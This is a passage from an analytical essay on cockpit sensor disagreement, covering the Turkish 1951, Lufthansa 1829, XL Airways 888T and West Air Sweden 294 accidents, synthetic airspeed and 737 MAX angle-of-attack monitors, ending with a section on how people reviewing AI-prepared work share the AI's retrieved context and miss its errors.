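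The captain's display showed -8 feet while the first officer's showed the correct height, but no alert drew attention to the difference between the altimeters. A third pilot, on board because the first officer was still in training on the airline's routes, mentioned the error to the captain. The crew did not know that the autothrottle used the left altimeter, which neither their manuals nor their training covered. A message that the altimeters disagreed would therefore have added little to what the captain had already heard, unless it also identified the autothrottle as the system at risk.

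The crew also had evidence of what the autothrottle was doing. The word "RETARD" appeared on both pilots' displays, and the engines idled for at least 84 seconds before the stick shaker started. But the controller had turned the aircraft towards the runway so late that it met the glide path from above. The pilots needed to slow down and descend, so idle thrust looked normal. The speed fell below the selected 144 knots at 750 feet, and at 126 knots the frame around the speed reading changed colour and began to flash. The pilots were still working through the landing checklist, although their airline required them to abandon an approach in poor visibility if they had not finished it by 1,000 feet.

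The stick shaker started at 460 feet, 24 seconds after the speed dropped below 144 knots. The first officer pushed the throttles forward, but the captain took over, and the autothrottle, still on, pulled them back. By the time the crew selected full thrust, nine seconds after the warning began, the aircraft had stalled at about 350 feet.

Boeing had known about this kind of failure since at least 2004, when its safety review board discussed two flights on which negative height readings had triggered the landing mode at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. After a statistical analysis and simulator tests, the board concluded that pilots had enough warnings to recover in time. That year Boeing also advised airlines not to use the associated autothrottle for an approach if a radio altimeter had failed before departure, but it gave no such advice for a failure in flight. Boeing later explained that there was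 no checklist because a checklist must start from a failure that an alert identifies, and this failure had no alert, which is also a good argument for adding one.

Some newer 737s had a partial remedy. From 2006 their autothrottle software compared the two altimeters and blocked the landing mode if they differed by more than 20 feet. It did not choose between the readings or tell the pilots that the altimeters disagreed. The altimeters on flight 1951 differed by almost 2,000 feet, but the aircraft was one of about 1,200 older ones with another manufacturer's autothrottle, which could not use the software. No regulator made the software mandatory. Tests after the accident showed that even the new software could not always keep the landing mode from engaging wrongly.

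The lack of an alert also left airlines and Boeing poorly informed. Recorded flight data showed several times as many false heights as pilots had reported. Two Turkish Airlines crews had similar faults shortly before the accident but did not report them, because the faults did not recur on the return flight and could not be reproduced on the ground. None of the 550 safety reports the airline received from its pilots in 2008 mentioned the radio altimeters. An automatic message might have led to more reports and repairs, as the missing "AOA DISAGREE" message might have done at Lion Air.

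The Dutch Safety Board asked Boeing and the regulators to consider a spoken or other audible low-speed warning. As long as the airspeed reading was correct, the warning would sound regardless of why the autothrottle had cut the power, though it would not reveal the faulty altimeter.

### Lufthansa 1829 and the outvoted vane

A computer with three sensors can reject a reading that disagrees with the other two, but if two sensors fail in the same way, it can reject the correct reading. On 5 November 2014, Lufthansa flight 1829, an Airbus A321, took off from Bilbao for Munich. According to Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014*, the first angle-of-attack vane stuck at 4.2 degrees eight minutes after takeoff. A minute later, the second stuck at 4.6 degrees, while the third still worked.

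Suppose the computers use the middle of the three readings. In this table, the values for the two stuck vanes come from the flight, and the values for the third are invented.

| True angle | Vane 1 (stuck) | Vane 2 (stuck) | Vane 3 (working) | Middle value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4° | 4.2° | 4.6° | 4.4° | 4.4° |
| 2.5° | 4.2° | 4.6° | 2.5° | 4.2° |
| 12° | 4.2° | 4.6° | 12° | 4.6° |

The vote gives the right answer only while the true angle lies between the two stuck readings. Outside that range, the middle value always comes from a stuck vane. If the computers also discard any sensor that stays too far from the others, they discard the only working vane. The remaining two differ by 0.4 degrees, so the computers detect no fault.

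The Lufthansa incident resembled the second row. In normal law, the A321 lowers the nose if the measured angle of attack exceeds a limit, and that limit falls as the Mach number rises. A stuck reading that was harmless early in the climb could therefore exceed the limit later, even though the aircraft was far from a stall. About 15 minutes after take-off, the captain noticed that the band marking this protection on the speed scale was growing.

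The *Interim Report* (2015) by the BFU, Germany's accident investigator, says that shortly before the aircraft reached 31,000 feet, the co-pilot also saw that the speed scale looked wrong and disconnected the autopilot. The aircraft then began to descend. A bulletin for crews, quoted in the pilots' forum thread *OEB Alpha Prot*, explains why this was hard to stop. In the worst case, the computers keep lowering the nose even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. If the aircraft speeds up as it descends, its rising Mach number lowers the limit further, so the computers keep pushing the nose down.

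The crew regained control after about a minute, having lost 4,000 feet, but a pilot still had to pull back on the stick to keep the nose up. AeroInside's *Lufthansa A321 near Bilbao on Nov 5th 2014* describes how the crew solved the problem by exchanging messages with the airline's maintenance staff on the ground. The staff first suggested switching off the third air data unit. This had no effect, presumably because the computers had already discarded the third vane's reading, and the crew switched the unit back on.

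Twelve minutes later, after reviewing the data, the staff wrote that the first two vanes seemed to be frozen. They suggested switching off the first two units, then added that switching off the second alone might be enough. The crew switched off the second, so the two frozen vanes could no longer outvote the third. The aircraft changed at once to alternate law, which does not push the nose down in this way, and the pilots no longer had to pull back. They flew on for about an hour and landed safely in Munich. According to a summary of the BFU report, however, the crew had to switch off two of the three units.

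The staff on the ground had a record of each vane's readings over time, which the vote lacked. An angle of 4.2 degrees is plausible at any given moment, but a vane that stays at exactly 4.2 degrees while the aircraft climbs and accelerates is probably stuck. A computer could run the same test on each vane separately, so the test would still work if the faulty vanes formed a majority. However, it would be slow to find a stuck vane in steady cruise, when the true angle hardly changes, and it would miss a vane that moved freely but read several degrees too high, like the one on Lion Air 610.

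### XL Airways 888T

The case in the third row of the table is more dangerous because the stuck vanes hide a real stall. On 27 November 2008, XL Airways Flight 888T, an A320, crashed into the Mediterranean near Perpignan, killing all seven people on board. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, water had entered the bodies of the vanes when staff rinsed the aircraft three days earlier. Shortly after the aircraft reached 32,000 feet, the water froze and the first two vanes stopped moving.

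While checking the aircraft's systems, the crew slowed it at low altitude to confirm that the computers would prevent a stall. The two stuck vanes still indicated a safe angle, so the protection did not work. The aircraft stalled and the pilots could not recover.

A single rinse had disabled two of the three vanes. To see what this does to a vote, suppose each vane sticks on one flight in 10,000. If the vanes fail independently, at least two of the three will stick on about

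3 × (1/10,000)² = 3 flights in 100 million

Now suppose that one in 20 of each vane's failures comes from an event that also affects another vane, such as rinsing. Such events must then occur on at least

(1/20) × (1/10,000) = 500 flights in 100 million

The numbers are invented, but the conclusion holds over a wide range of values. Even when only a small share of vane faults have a common cause, they can account for almost all the cases in which the vote fails, and making each vane more resistant to independent faults would barely reduce those failures.

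### West Air Sweden 294

On the night of 8 January 2016, a Bombardier CRJ200 was carrying mail from Oslo to Tromsø. It had a system that compared the two pilots' displays and alerted them to differences, but the alert disappeared from each pilot's display just when that pilot needed it. The Swedish Accident Investigation Authority's *Accident in Oajevágge, Norrbotten County, Sweden on 8 January 2016* (2016) reconstructs what the two pilots saw.

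The aircraft was flying level at 33,000 feet, with no moon and no visible horizon, and the captain was briefing the approach. The inertial unit that supplied his display failed but continued to mark its data as valid. His display showed the nose rising to about 15 degrees after two seconds and past 30 within about five. The first officer's display, which used the other inertial unit, correctly showed level flight. A separate standby attitude indicator was probably working too.

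When the displays differed by more than 4 degrees in pitch, the letters "PIT" flashed in amber on both. But when the pitch exceeded 30 degrees up or 20 degrees down, or the bank exceeded 65 degrees, the displays "decluttered", removing less important information so that a pilot could concentrate on recovering. The designers had included the disagreement caution in the information to remove, so it disappeared from the captain's display after flashing at most four times. Large red arrows appeared, directing him to lower the nose.

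The captain lowered the nose sharply enough to lift both pilots against their straps. About 13 seconds after the fault began, the aircraft was diving so steeply that the first officer's display also decluttered, removing all but essential information. Its arrows pointed up while the captain's pointed down, and neither display now showed that the two disagreed. Four seconds later, the aircraft exceeded its maximum operating speed. It hit the ground upside down 80 seconds after the fault began, killing both pilots.

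The captain's own body could have given him a clue. His display showed the nose rising at about 6 degrees, or 0.105 radians, per second, and the aircraft was travelling at 422 knots, about 217 metres per second. If its path had really curved upwards at that rate, the extra force would have been

217 × 0.105 / 9.8 ≈ 2.3 g

If the captain's display had been correct, the pilots would have felt more than three times their normal weight, but they felt nothing unusual until he pushed the nose down. He had only seconds to notice that feeling his normal weight was evidence against the display.

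The aircraft also gave spoken "bank angle" warnings. These came from the working inertial unit, so they were probably correct, but they did not include a direction. The first officer called for a right turn, then a left turn, and the captain later said to continue right. Neither pilot mentioned the standby indicator.

No manual explained that decluttering removed the caution. The pilots' training simulator kept the caution on the display at extreme attitudes, which the investigators confirmed by flying it themselves. A pilot trained there could reasonably have taken the missing caution to mean that the two displays agreed. The investigators considered the caution's removal a design weakness and argued that the displays should not declutter automatically when they disagree, because the system cannot determine which attitude is real.

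It is less clear that keeping the caution would have saved the aircraft. The first officer's display kept showing it for eight or nine seconds after it disappeared from the captain's, but neither pilot referred to it. The autopilot's disconnection alarm was sounding continuously, and during the first 12 seconds the pilots exchanged only exclamations. "PIT" also does not indicate which display is wrong. With more time, the pilots could have checked the standby indicator and turned a switch to supply both displays from the good unit.

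The Swedish Accident Investigation Authority therefore put as much weight on what pilots say as on what they see. It recommended that pilots throughout commercial aviation use standard calls in unexpected situations. In one example, a pilot who sees the pitch increasing calls "nose high" and the other pilot has to confirm it. If the second pilot's display shows level flight, the pilots discover the disagreement without any electronic comparison. This would work for many faults that designers have not foreseen, but in this case the first officer would have had to answer within about three seconds, before the captain began to push the nose down.

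### One value or a warning?

Having the computer choose one value works well for ordinary single failures. According to Airbus' *Safety first #26* (2018), the crew of an A320, A330 or A340 does not lose any aircraft systems when one pitot tube is disturbed. The A380 has four airspeed probes and can tolerate faults in two. If pilots had to judge each of these cases, they would have more work at a busy time and would sometimes choose badly.

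Alerts also compete for pilots' attention. The FAA's *Electronic Flight Displays* asks manufacturers to limit messages to those that matter for operating the aircraft, and warns that too much blinking makes blinking less effective. Because healthy sensors never match exactly, a comparison needs a tolerance and a delay. A narrow tolerance produces false alarms, while a wide one can miss a real fault or detect it late. On the CRJ200, the caution appeared 0.7 seconds after the difference passed 4 degrees, and its chime came at least a second later. Those delays would matter little if a fault developed slowly, but on flight 294 they took up much of the time before the display removed the caution.

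The argument for showing disagreement is strongest when most of the sensors are wrong. Airbus describes an A320 that took off after staff had de-iced its wings and tail but not its fuselage. Ridges of ice ahead of the pitot tubes disturbed the airflow. Of the three airspeed sources, the first read up to 35 knots too low and the third up to 40 knots too low. A simple majority vote could have favoured these two over the second. The flight control computers instead changed to alternate law, and the crew lost the autopilot and autothrust.

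At 1,500 feet the message "NAV ADR DISAGREE" appeared, meaning that the air data sources differed. The pilots compared all three airspeeds with the ground speed on the navigation display, which did not depend on the pitot tubes. They switched off the first and third sources, flew back using the second and landed. They could overrule the majority because they knew the sources disagreed and had a different kind of evidence to check them against. The pilots of Air France 447 had to work out for themselves that their airspeeds had failed.

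This crew also had favourable conditions. The aircraft was close to the airport, the error stayed within 40 knots, and the pilots had time to compare four numbers. But the captain of flight 294 had to react to a false attitude within seconds, so just displaying a disagreement works better for airspeed than for attitude.

The simulator tests in these investigations do not show which design is better. Boeing used its tests in 2004 to judge whether pilots had enough warnings, and the Swedish investigators used theirs to find out what the simulator displayed. A useful experiment would give similar crews the same failures, with a disagreement alert for only some of the crews, and would include failures where most of the sensors were wrong.

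### Certification rules

EASA's rule on alerts for large aircraft, CS 25.1322, requires an alert to give the crew the information they need to identify a problem and decide what to do. Pilots must be able to notice and understand the alert in all foreseeable conditions, including when several alerts appear together, and it must disappear when the problem ends. The rule ranks alerts by urgency. A warning requires an immediate response, while a caution requires immediate attention but allows a later response. EASA's *CRD to NPA 2009-12* (2011) describes the wording as fully harmonised with the FAA's proposed rule.

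"PIT" on the CRJ200 met only part of this standard. It indicated a problem but didn't help the pilots choose a display, and it disappeared while the problem continued. But the aircraft dated from 1993, long before the current wording was written.

The Swedish recommendation changed the guidance for later designs. In January 2020 EASA proposed that certain alerts should stay visible when a display declutters, and it later adopted the change. EASA's *Reply to Safety Recommendation SWED-2016-005* quotes the new text, under which comparison alerts for the required flight instruments should remain on the main display as long as the readings are shown. The FAA has drafted its own clarification of what should stay on a decluttered display.

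Existing aircraft are harder to change. EASA reviewed European designs and found similar displays on some Dassault Falcon 2000, 2000EX and 50EX business jets. It decided that modifying the displays would be impractical because new software would be costly and the displays would soon be obsolete. Dassault was to inform the operators instead. Telling pilots is a weaker safeguard than keeping the caution visible, but it at least corrects the belief that the sensors must agree when no caution appears.

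### Recommending a source

A system can announce that sensors disagree and recommend a source, which is a middle course between choosing silently and leaving everything to the pilots. An industry safety plan, summarised in SKYbrary's *SE034*, calls for something similar in new aircraft. They should detect conflicting attitude, speed and altitude data, announce the conflict and, where feasible, remove misleading data, including data from a faulty external sensor.

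Such a system might have worked on flight 294. The aircraft had three attitude sources, but the comparison used only the two main displays. A computer that used all three could have detected that the standby indicator agreed with the first officer's display, removed the false attitude from the captain's display and directed him to the standby. It would have had to act before he reacted, so blanking the false display quickly would probably have mattered more than the message explaining why.

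The same method would have produced bad advice on the other flights. On Lufthansa 1829, a majority-based recommendation would have rejected the only working vane, much as the maintenance staff first suggested switching off the only good air data unit. On the A320 with ice on its nose, it could have rejected the airspeed source that the crew used to get home. In both cases, a confident recommendation could have been worse than simply showing that the sensors disagreed, because the pilots would have had less reason to check it.

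A recommendation is safer if it includes the reason. "Vanes 1 and 2 have not moved for six minutes" would give the crew something to check, but "vane 3 rejected" would not. The recommendation is safer still if the reason comes from a different kind of measurement, as when the A320's crew used ground speed to choose between airspeeds. Airbus applied that idea to the A350, which automatically displays a backup speed if all four airspeed probes are affected.

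## Backup speed displays and synthetic airspeed

An aircraft can estimate its airspeed without a pitot tube because the lift from its wing depends on how fast it is flying. Engineers call this estimate synthetic airspeed. It is a dissimilar reference, a second estimate based on a different physical principle, so it can expose a fault that affects every pitot tube at once. But it relies on other inputs, which can also be wrong.

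### Speed from lift

Lift grows with the square of speed. In steady flight it equals the aircraft's weight times the load factor, which is 1 in level flight and rises in a turn or a pull-up. Solving for speed gives

V = √(2nW / (ρ S C_L))

Here V is the speed, n the load factor, W the weight in newtons, ρ the density of the air and S the area of the wing. C_L, the lift coefficient, measures how much lift the wing produces for its size at a given speed and air density. It rises with the angle of attack until the wing stalls, and the manufacturer knows the relationship for each flap setting, so the angle-of-attack vanes can take the place of the pitot tubes.

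Take an aircraft of 60 tonnes, which weighs 588,600 newtons, with 122.6 square metres of wing. These are roughly the figures for an Airbus A320. In level flight at sea-level density (1.225 kilograms per cubic metre) with a C_L of 0.6, its speed is

V = √(2 × 1 × 588,600 / (1.225 × 122.6 × 0.6)) ≈ 114 metres per second

or about 222 knots. An ordinary airspeed indicator also assumes sea-level density, so at moderate speeds the formula gives the figure the pilot expects to see at any height. The calculation does not need the static ports either.

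The speed estimate does need the load factor, which accelerometers measure. In a level turn at 45 degrees of bank, the load factor is 1.41, and a computer that left it at 1 would show a speed 16% too low. The next table shows how other errors would change the estimate at two speeds. Its values are based on an assumed change in C_L of 0.09 per degree of angle of attack, a plausible round figure.

| Error | Shown at a true 222 knots | Shown at a true 300 knots |
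|---|---|---|
| Weight 10% too low | 211 | 285 |
| Weight 10% too high | 233 | 315 |
| Angle of attack 1° too high | 207 | 266 |
| Angle of attack 1° too low | 241 | 352 |

A small vane error affects the airspeed estimate much more at high speed, because the angle of attack is small and one degree is a large fraction of it. The estimate is therefore most accurate at low speed, where pilots most need to know how close they are to a stall. It fails after the stall, because lift stops rising with the angle of attack.

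Weight matters less, but it can be a shared input if the crew enter it before departure, since both the backup speed and the speeds they plan to fly may depend on that figure. Suppose they enter 54 tonnes for the 60-tonne aircraft. The backup speed is about 5% too low, and so is the approach speed they calculate, since both vary with the square root of weight. The two errors cancel, so a pilot who holds the calculated speed on the backup display is flying at the right speed for 60 tonnes. The errors do not cancel near a fixed upper limit, such as the maximum speed with the flaps out, where the aircraft could be 5% too fast while the display showed it at the limit.

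### Airbus's coloured scale

Crews without a usable airspeed reading have traditionally flown by pitch and thrust. *Unreliable Speed*, Barthe's December 2007 article in Airbus's safety magazine, describes tables that give both settings for each phase of flight, according to weight, altitude and flap position. Airbus developed the Back-Up Speed Scale to replace these tables. It was optional on the A320, A330 and A340 and standard on the A380.

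The backup speed scale appears when the crew switch off all three air data units. It replaces the normal speed scale on both pilots' displays with coloured bands derived from the angle of attack. The pilot adjusts pitch and thrust to stay in the green band, which lies above the stall and below the structural speed limit. Crews flying by the tables had to leave one air data unit on, even if they distrusted it, because the stall warning received the angle of attack through those units. Aircraft with the new scale send the angle through the inertial units instead, so the stall warning still works when all the air data units are off.

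Satellite altitude replaces pressure altitude at the same time. On Aeroperú 603, this would have given the pilots an altitude reading unaffected by the tape. Where satellite signals are being spoofed, however, the switch could replace a correct altitude with a false one.

The coloured scale works only below 25,000 feet, so it could not have helped the Air France 447 crew when ice blocked their pitot tubes at 35,000 feet. Switching off the air data units would also have discarded three airspeed readings that became valid again within about a minute. Barthe advised crews in immediate danger to fly the memorised pitch and thrust first, so they would use the scale only after the danger had passed.

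### The digital backup speed

Airbus later displayed the estimate as a number. According to Airbus' *Further Preventing Loss of Control In-flight*, it is calculated from angle of attack, weight and load factor, and is accurate to plus or minus 15 knots. The display puts a line through the last digit so that pilots do not read it too precisely. Each pilot has a button to turn the backup speed on and off, because most pitot icing is temporary. The fault messages also show the status of all three air data units and which source the crew should select, which no message showed on Air France 447.

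The digital speed is available at every altitude. By 2026 it was installed on 31% of the A320 family and 11% of A330s, and was in development for the A380, according to Airbus' *Safety Beyond Standard* (2026). Aircraft that already have the right computers need only a software update, which takes about five hours. Airbus supplies the software to airlines for free, so the low share on the A330 probably reflects older equipment or slow uptake more than price.

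The aircraft's computers can use the estimate too. Before the upgrade, the autopilot, flight director and autothrust needed two airspeed sources that agreed. Now a computer can check a single remaining source against the estimate, so more of the automation stays on.

| Air data still available | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| One air data unit | All three disconnect | All three stay on, without automatic landing |
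| Only the digital backup speed | All three disconnect | All three stay on in modes that the crew set by hand |
| None | All three disconnect | With flaps and landing gear up, they hold height and heading |

Synthetic airspeed removes the sudden handover that began the Air France accident, but a wrong estimate can mislead both the pilots and the computers. The pilots see the estimate on their displays, and the computers use it to decide which airspeed is good enough for the autopilot.

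Adding a source that does not use the vanes can limit that risk. Airbus' *Airspeed information, whatever the conditions* describes a function that automatically finds and removes a faulty airspeed, and computes a backup from other sensors if all the pitot tubes are wrong. Those sensors can include the engine, which Airbus considers less sensitive than a pitot tube to dust, insects and ice.

### When the vanes freeze as well

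Pitot tubes and angle-of-attack vanes work on different principles, but both are exposed to the same weather. In December 2017 EASA ordered a change to the flight manual for A320-family aircraft with the original coloured scale. New work on blocked vanes had shown that the scale could be wrong if ice affected two of them at once. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2017-0257R1* (2018), a corrected version, gave airlines 30 days to add a procedure and brief their crews. The FAA issued a matching order, which the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Airplanes* summarises, and neither order required new hardware.

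The formula shows why a frozen vane is dangerous. If the vane sticks at the angle where C_L is 0.6, the 60-tonne aircraft's backup speed in level flight stays at 222 knots whether the aircraft is accelerating or slowing towards a stall. The crew hope to see a steady reading in the green band, so this one would look reassuring. They could detect the fault by deliberately changing speed and watching whether the display followed, or by comparing the display with ground speed, but they would have to suspect the backup after already losing the main instruments.

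On Lufthansa 1829 and XL Airways 888T, the computers rejected a working angle-of-attack vane because the frozen ones agreed with each other. Regulators are still dealing with frozen vanes. In August 2026 the FAA proposed extra vane heaters for some older 737s (the -300, -400 and -500). Ryan (2026), in *FAA Proposes Fix For Freezing 737 AOA Sensors*, reports that MD-90s with related sensors had given false stick-shaker warnings as they accelerated at the top of the climb. Water had entered the pivots, and some sensors did not produce enough heat to keep it from freezing. The heaters would cost $2,125 per aircraft, but other changes could add as much as $109,883.

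### The enhanced system on the 737 MAX

Even after Boeing redesigned MCAS, a bad vane could still distort the MAX's speed and altitude readings, although the aircraft does not use its vanes to estimate speed. During the grounding, EASA pushed for a third sensor to supplement the two vanes. The aviation journalist Guy Norris wrote in 2021 that EASA agreed to let the aircraft fly again after Boeing promised a "synthetic" sensor that would draw on other data.

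Aviation Week's *New Federal Law Mandates Safety System Upgrades For 737 MAX* accordingly describes the system as a third source of angle-of-attack data. Boeing's engineers describe something narrower. In Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026), the enhanced system consists of five software monitors that check whether each existing vane behaves as it should. Boeing does not mention a continuously calculated third angle that the computers compare with the other two. Boeing explains three of the checks:

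- As the nose rises at take-off, each vane should swing briefly to a high angle.
- Once the aircraft has gained enough speed, the vane should return to near zero.
- A vane that a bird has struck may jump to a very high angle and lose its heating current.

If a vane fails a check, the software blocks that vane's reading from other systems or replaces it with a default value. The pilots' displays then show an "AOA FAIL" message that identifies the vane as left or right. The pilots of Lion Air 610 received no message about the vanes.

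A third vane would have allowed a majority vote, but two frozen vanes could outvote a working one. Boeing's monitors check each vane against the reading expected for what the aircraft is doing, so in principle they can reject both. If both had frozen before departure, for example, neither would swing at take-off. However, the expected reading is clearest in a few phases of flight, whereas a third vane measures all the time. The monitors also need other data, such as airspeed to establish that the aircraft is fast enough for a vane to read near zero, and a blocked pitot tube could make that airspeed wrong.

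The three checks fit the two MAX accidents well. The Ethiopian vane jumped to 74.5 degrees and its heater failed, the pattern Boeing gives for a bird strike. On Lion Air 610, the vane read about 21 degrees too high, so it could not have returned to near zero. However, the stick shaker might have started before the aircraft was fast enough for that check. None of the three clearly covers a vane that freezes at an ordinary angle in the climb, as on Lufthansa 1829, but the remaining two may.

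### How strong is Boeing's evidence?

Boeing says its engineers found every angle-of-attack sensor failure in several million flight records from the MAX and the previous 737 generation, and concluded that the monitors would have caught them all. It also reports that the monitors worked every time its test pilots simulated a failure in flight.

The search is useful evidence, but Boeing does not give the number of failures, and it may be small. Suppose the records covered 5 million flights of two hours. At the rate KNKT found for all 737s, one false stick shaker in about 10 million hours, they would contain a single case. At its rougher estimate for vane failures on the MAX, one in a million hours, they would contain ten. Milder failures that did not set off the shaker would add to both figures. A system that catches only 74% of failures would still catch ten in a row about one time in 20:

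0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05

So ten successes out of ten would not rule out a system that misses a quarter of failures. Engineers can also design checks to fit the past failures they know about, and the next failure may be different. Boeing also gives no false-alarm rate, which matters because a monitor that rejected good vanes would remove a stall warning the crew might need.

The FAA has accepted the system as part of the 737-10's design. The aircraft's certificate means that it met the safety requirements, but doesn't confirm Boeing's claim about past failures.

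### Silencing the stick shaker

The MAX also gets a switch that lets pilots stop a false stick shaker. Transport Canada insisted on the switch because it believed the constant noise and vibration made the aircraft harder to fly safely. While the switch was in development, EASA and Transport Canada let crews pull a circuit breaker instead, according to Aviation Week. The FAA opposed this because looking for the breaker would take a pilot's attention off the aircraft.

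A switch is quicker to find, but it does not help the crew judge whether the warning is false. Boeing presents it as a backup for a failure that the monitors miss, in which case the pilots would have no "AOA FAIL" message to help them decide whether to use it. A convenient switch would have let the captain of Aeroperú 603 silence a true stall warning. A crew should therefore check attitude, thrust and all the available speeds before silencing the shaker, since a false one is tiring but rarely has to stop within seconds.

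### The 2022 law

Congress required both improvements as part of a compromise over a larger omission, the 737's lack of a modern alerting system that ranks its messages and helps the crew deal with failures. The FAA had exempted the MAX from parts of its alerting rules after Boeing argued that compliance would add cost and training to a safe design. A December 2020 law then barred the FAA from certifying new airliner designs without a modern alerting system after 27 December 2022. When the deadline passed, the FAA had still not certified the smallest and largest versions of the MAX, the 737-7 and 737-10.

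Two days later, a new law lifted the ban for applications made before the end of 2020. In return, it required Boeing to pay for a "synthetic enhanced angle-of-attack system" and a means to shut off stall and overspeed warnings on the MAX, or equivalent changes. Under *Title 49* of the U.S. Code, starting one year after the FAA certifies the 737-10, it may not issue an airworthiness certificate to any newly built MAX without these improvements. Three years after that certification, nobody may operate a MAX that lacks them.

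The bargain addresses the fault that contributed to both crashes, but it leaves the 737 without the broader system. If a static port were blocked, for example, a MAX crew would still have to work out for themselves that several alerts had one cause.

Tying the deadlines to one aircraft also made them depend on Boeing's schedule. In 2021 Norris reported that Boeing planned to certify the 737-10 in 2023, which would have put the final deadline in 2026. The FAA certified it on 20 October 2026. The deadlines are now October 2027 for new aircraft and October 2029 for the existing fleet, 11 years after the Lion Air 610 crash (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*).

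### The 737-7, the 737-10 and the retrofit

The FAA approved the 737-7 first, on 3 August 2026. In its statement, the FAA (2026) said it had required changes to the flight-control software, crew alerts and engine anti-ice system, but did not mention the enhanced angle-of-attack system. The agency's December 2025 notice to airlines, *Safety Enhancements to Flightcrew Alerting on Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft*, lists the 737-7 among the models that operators will have to upgrade unless Boeing installs the improvements during production. Southwest Airlines could receive the first 737-7 as soon as 14 December, according to *Boeing days away from first 737 Max 7 delivery to Southwest* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026).

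The 737-10 is the first aircraft to have the enhanced system from the start, and the first airliner that the FAA certified under the full requirements of the 2020 law. Boeing's *737-10 completes final certification flight* (2026) reported on 28 July that the company's system safety assessments were 32% complete, and the FAA issued the certificate 12 weeks later. The percentage may count only finished documents, so the quick finish does not show that the review was hasty.

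Canadian and European regulators are still conducting their own reviews of the 737-10, including the safety features they asked for. *Canada closes in on final approvals for first Boeing 737 Max 10* (Johnsson and Slutsken, 2026) reports that Transport Canada expects to finish in early 2027. The regulators' conclusions will be useful because these agencies wanted more than the FAA did in 2020.

Most of the work will be retrofitting aircraft already in service. Boeing had delivered nearly 2,500 MAX aircraft by the end of September 2026, according to the company release in ATC News' *U.S. FAA certifies Boeing 737-10, largest member of 737 MAX family* (2026). Upgrading all of them in the three years to October 2029 would mean about 70 a month, plus any that Boeing still builds without the system. Each needs a new cockpit panel as well as software. In *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements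 on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025), the FAA undertakes to monitor the retrofit of US-registered aircraft. Other countries will probably follow, since Boeing promised EASA the same changes for aircraft already in service.

### Do pilots fly better with these displays?

In their accounts, the manufacturers give reasons to expect a benefit but no measurements of it. Boeing quotes its deputy chief pilot as saying that airlines that saw a demonstration of the enhanced system "all love it". A demonstration can show that pilots like a display, but not how they react when a failure surprises them at night. Boeing had already misjudged how pilots would react to a surprise failure when it tested MCAS in simulators.

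Airbus reports that a separate upgrade, which keeps the autopilot on after several kinds of failure, has cut autopilot losses from system failures by 70%. This measured result covers faults in the flight management and landing gear systems as well as air data, and it does not show how pilots fly without the automation.

Accident statistics will not soon show whether these displays improve safety. Airbus counts no fatal loss-of-control accidents on its aircraft in the past ten years, and about one serious upset every two years. Even if a display prevented half of the upsets, it would take decades for a clear effect to appear.

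The Air France accident gives some reason to doubt that a backup speed is enough, because the correct speed returned to the left-hand display and did not save the aircraft. A backup speed helps most when a crew know they have no reliable one. A crew who have stopped believing their instruments may distrust another, and the message that explains the failure may help them more than the speed itself. Airbus has also developed a limit on how far a pilot can raise the nose in alternate law, which would have acted directly on the inputs that stalled flight 447. It is installed on 20% of the A320 family and, so far, on no A330s.

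Airlines should be able to get better evidence by comparing recorded flights with similar pitot faults on aircraft with and without the backup speed function. Airbus says the function activates more than once a day across the fleet, and most A320s still fly without it. The comparison could look at how far the altitude strayed, how long the pilots took to set a safe pitch and whether the stall warning sounded, with BEA's thirteen earlier cases as a baseline. It would have to allow for differences in training and aircraft age, and for the autopilot staying on more often in the upgraded aircraft, but it would test the displays on pilots who did not know a failure was coming.

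## People who review AI work through the AI's own context

A backup airspeed helps pilots because it does not come from the pitot tubes. People who check AI work often have no such independent source. Before answering a question, an AI system may search for documents, read some of them and run programs, called tools, that look up records or do calculations. Everything it gathers is its retrieved context. The reviewer usually sees the answer with some of this context attached, so the reviewer and the system depend on the same documents.

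### From search to approval

Suppose a haulage company wants to send a 40-tonne lorry over a bridge, and the local council uses an AI system to prepare the permit. The system searches the council's files and reads the most relevant results, including an engineer's report that gives the bridge's limit as 44 tonnes. It then looks up the bridge in the council's database, which also gives 44 tonnes. It writes a short summary with citations and recommends approval. An officer reads the summary, checks the passages it cites and signs the permit.

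But an inspector cut the limit to 26 tonnes last month. The new report is in a folder the search does not cover, and nobody has updated the database. The officer finds that the summary matches the passages and that the old report matches the database. The second match is weak evidence, because a clerk copied the database figure from that report years ago. Similarly, the controller confirmed a false altitude for the crew of Aeroperú 603.

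Other things could have gone wrong with the permit, and the officer's chances of noticing them vary.

| Fault | Example | What the officer could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Misquotation | The summary gives 44 tonnes, but the report gives 34 | The numbers differ |
| Bad reasoning | The system compares the limit with the lorry's empty weight | The conclusion does not follow |
| Omitted condition | The report allows 44 tonnes only on the newer span | The condition, but only by reading beyond the cited passage |
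| Missing document | The search does not cover the new inspection | Usually nothing |
| Stale record | The database still has the old limit | Nothing, unless the record shows its date |
| False tool result | The tool returns the limit of a neighbouring bridge | Nothing, if the figure is plausible |

The officer can catch a misquotation because the file contains the evidence against it, but nothing in the file shows that a document is missing, so a more careful officer would miss the omission too. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out more generally in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that whether overseers catch errors depends on whether the errors are detectable, as well as on the overseers' ability. They also warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

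### Checking claims with passages or explanations

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 online workers to judge whether claims were true. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia and tried to make them deceptive. Each worker judged 20 claims, half of them true. One group of 16 saw only the claims. Each of the other groups also saw either ten paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia, ChatGPT's verdict and explanation, both, or a pair of ChatGPT explanations arguing for and against the claim.

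Overall, people who read the explanations were right 74% of the time, compared with 73% for those who read the paragraphs and 59% for those who saw only the claim. They also needed about one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But the results differed depending on whether ChatGPT's verdict was right.

| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
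| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Ten paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% |

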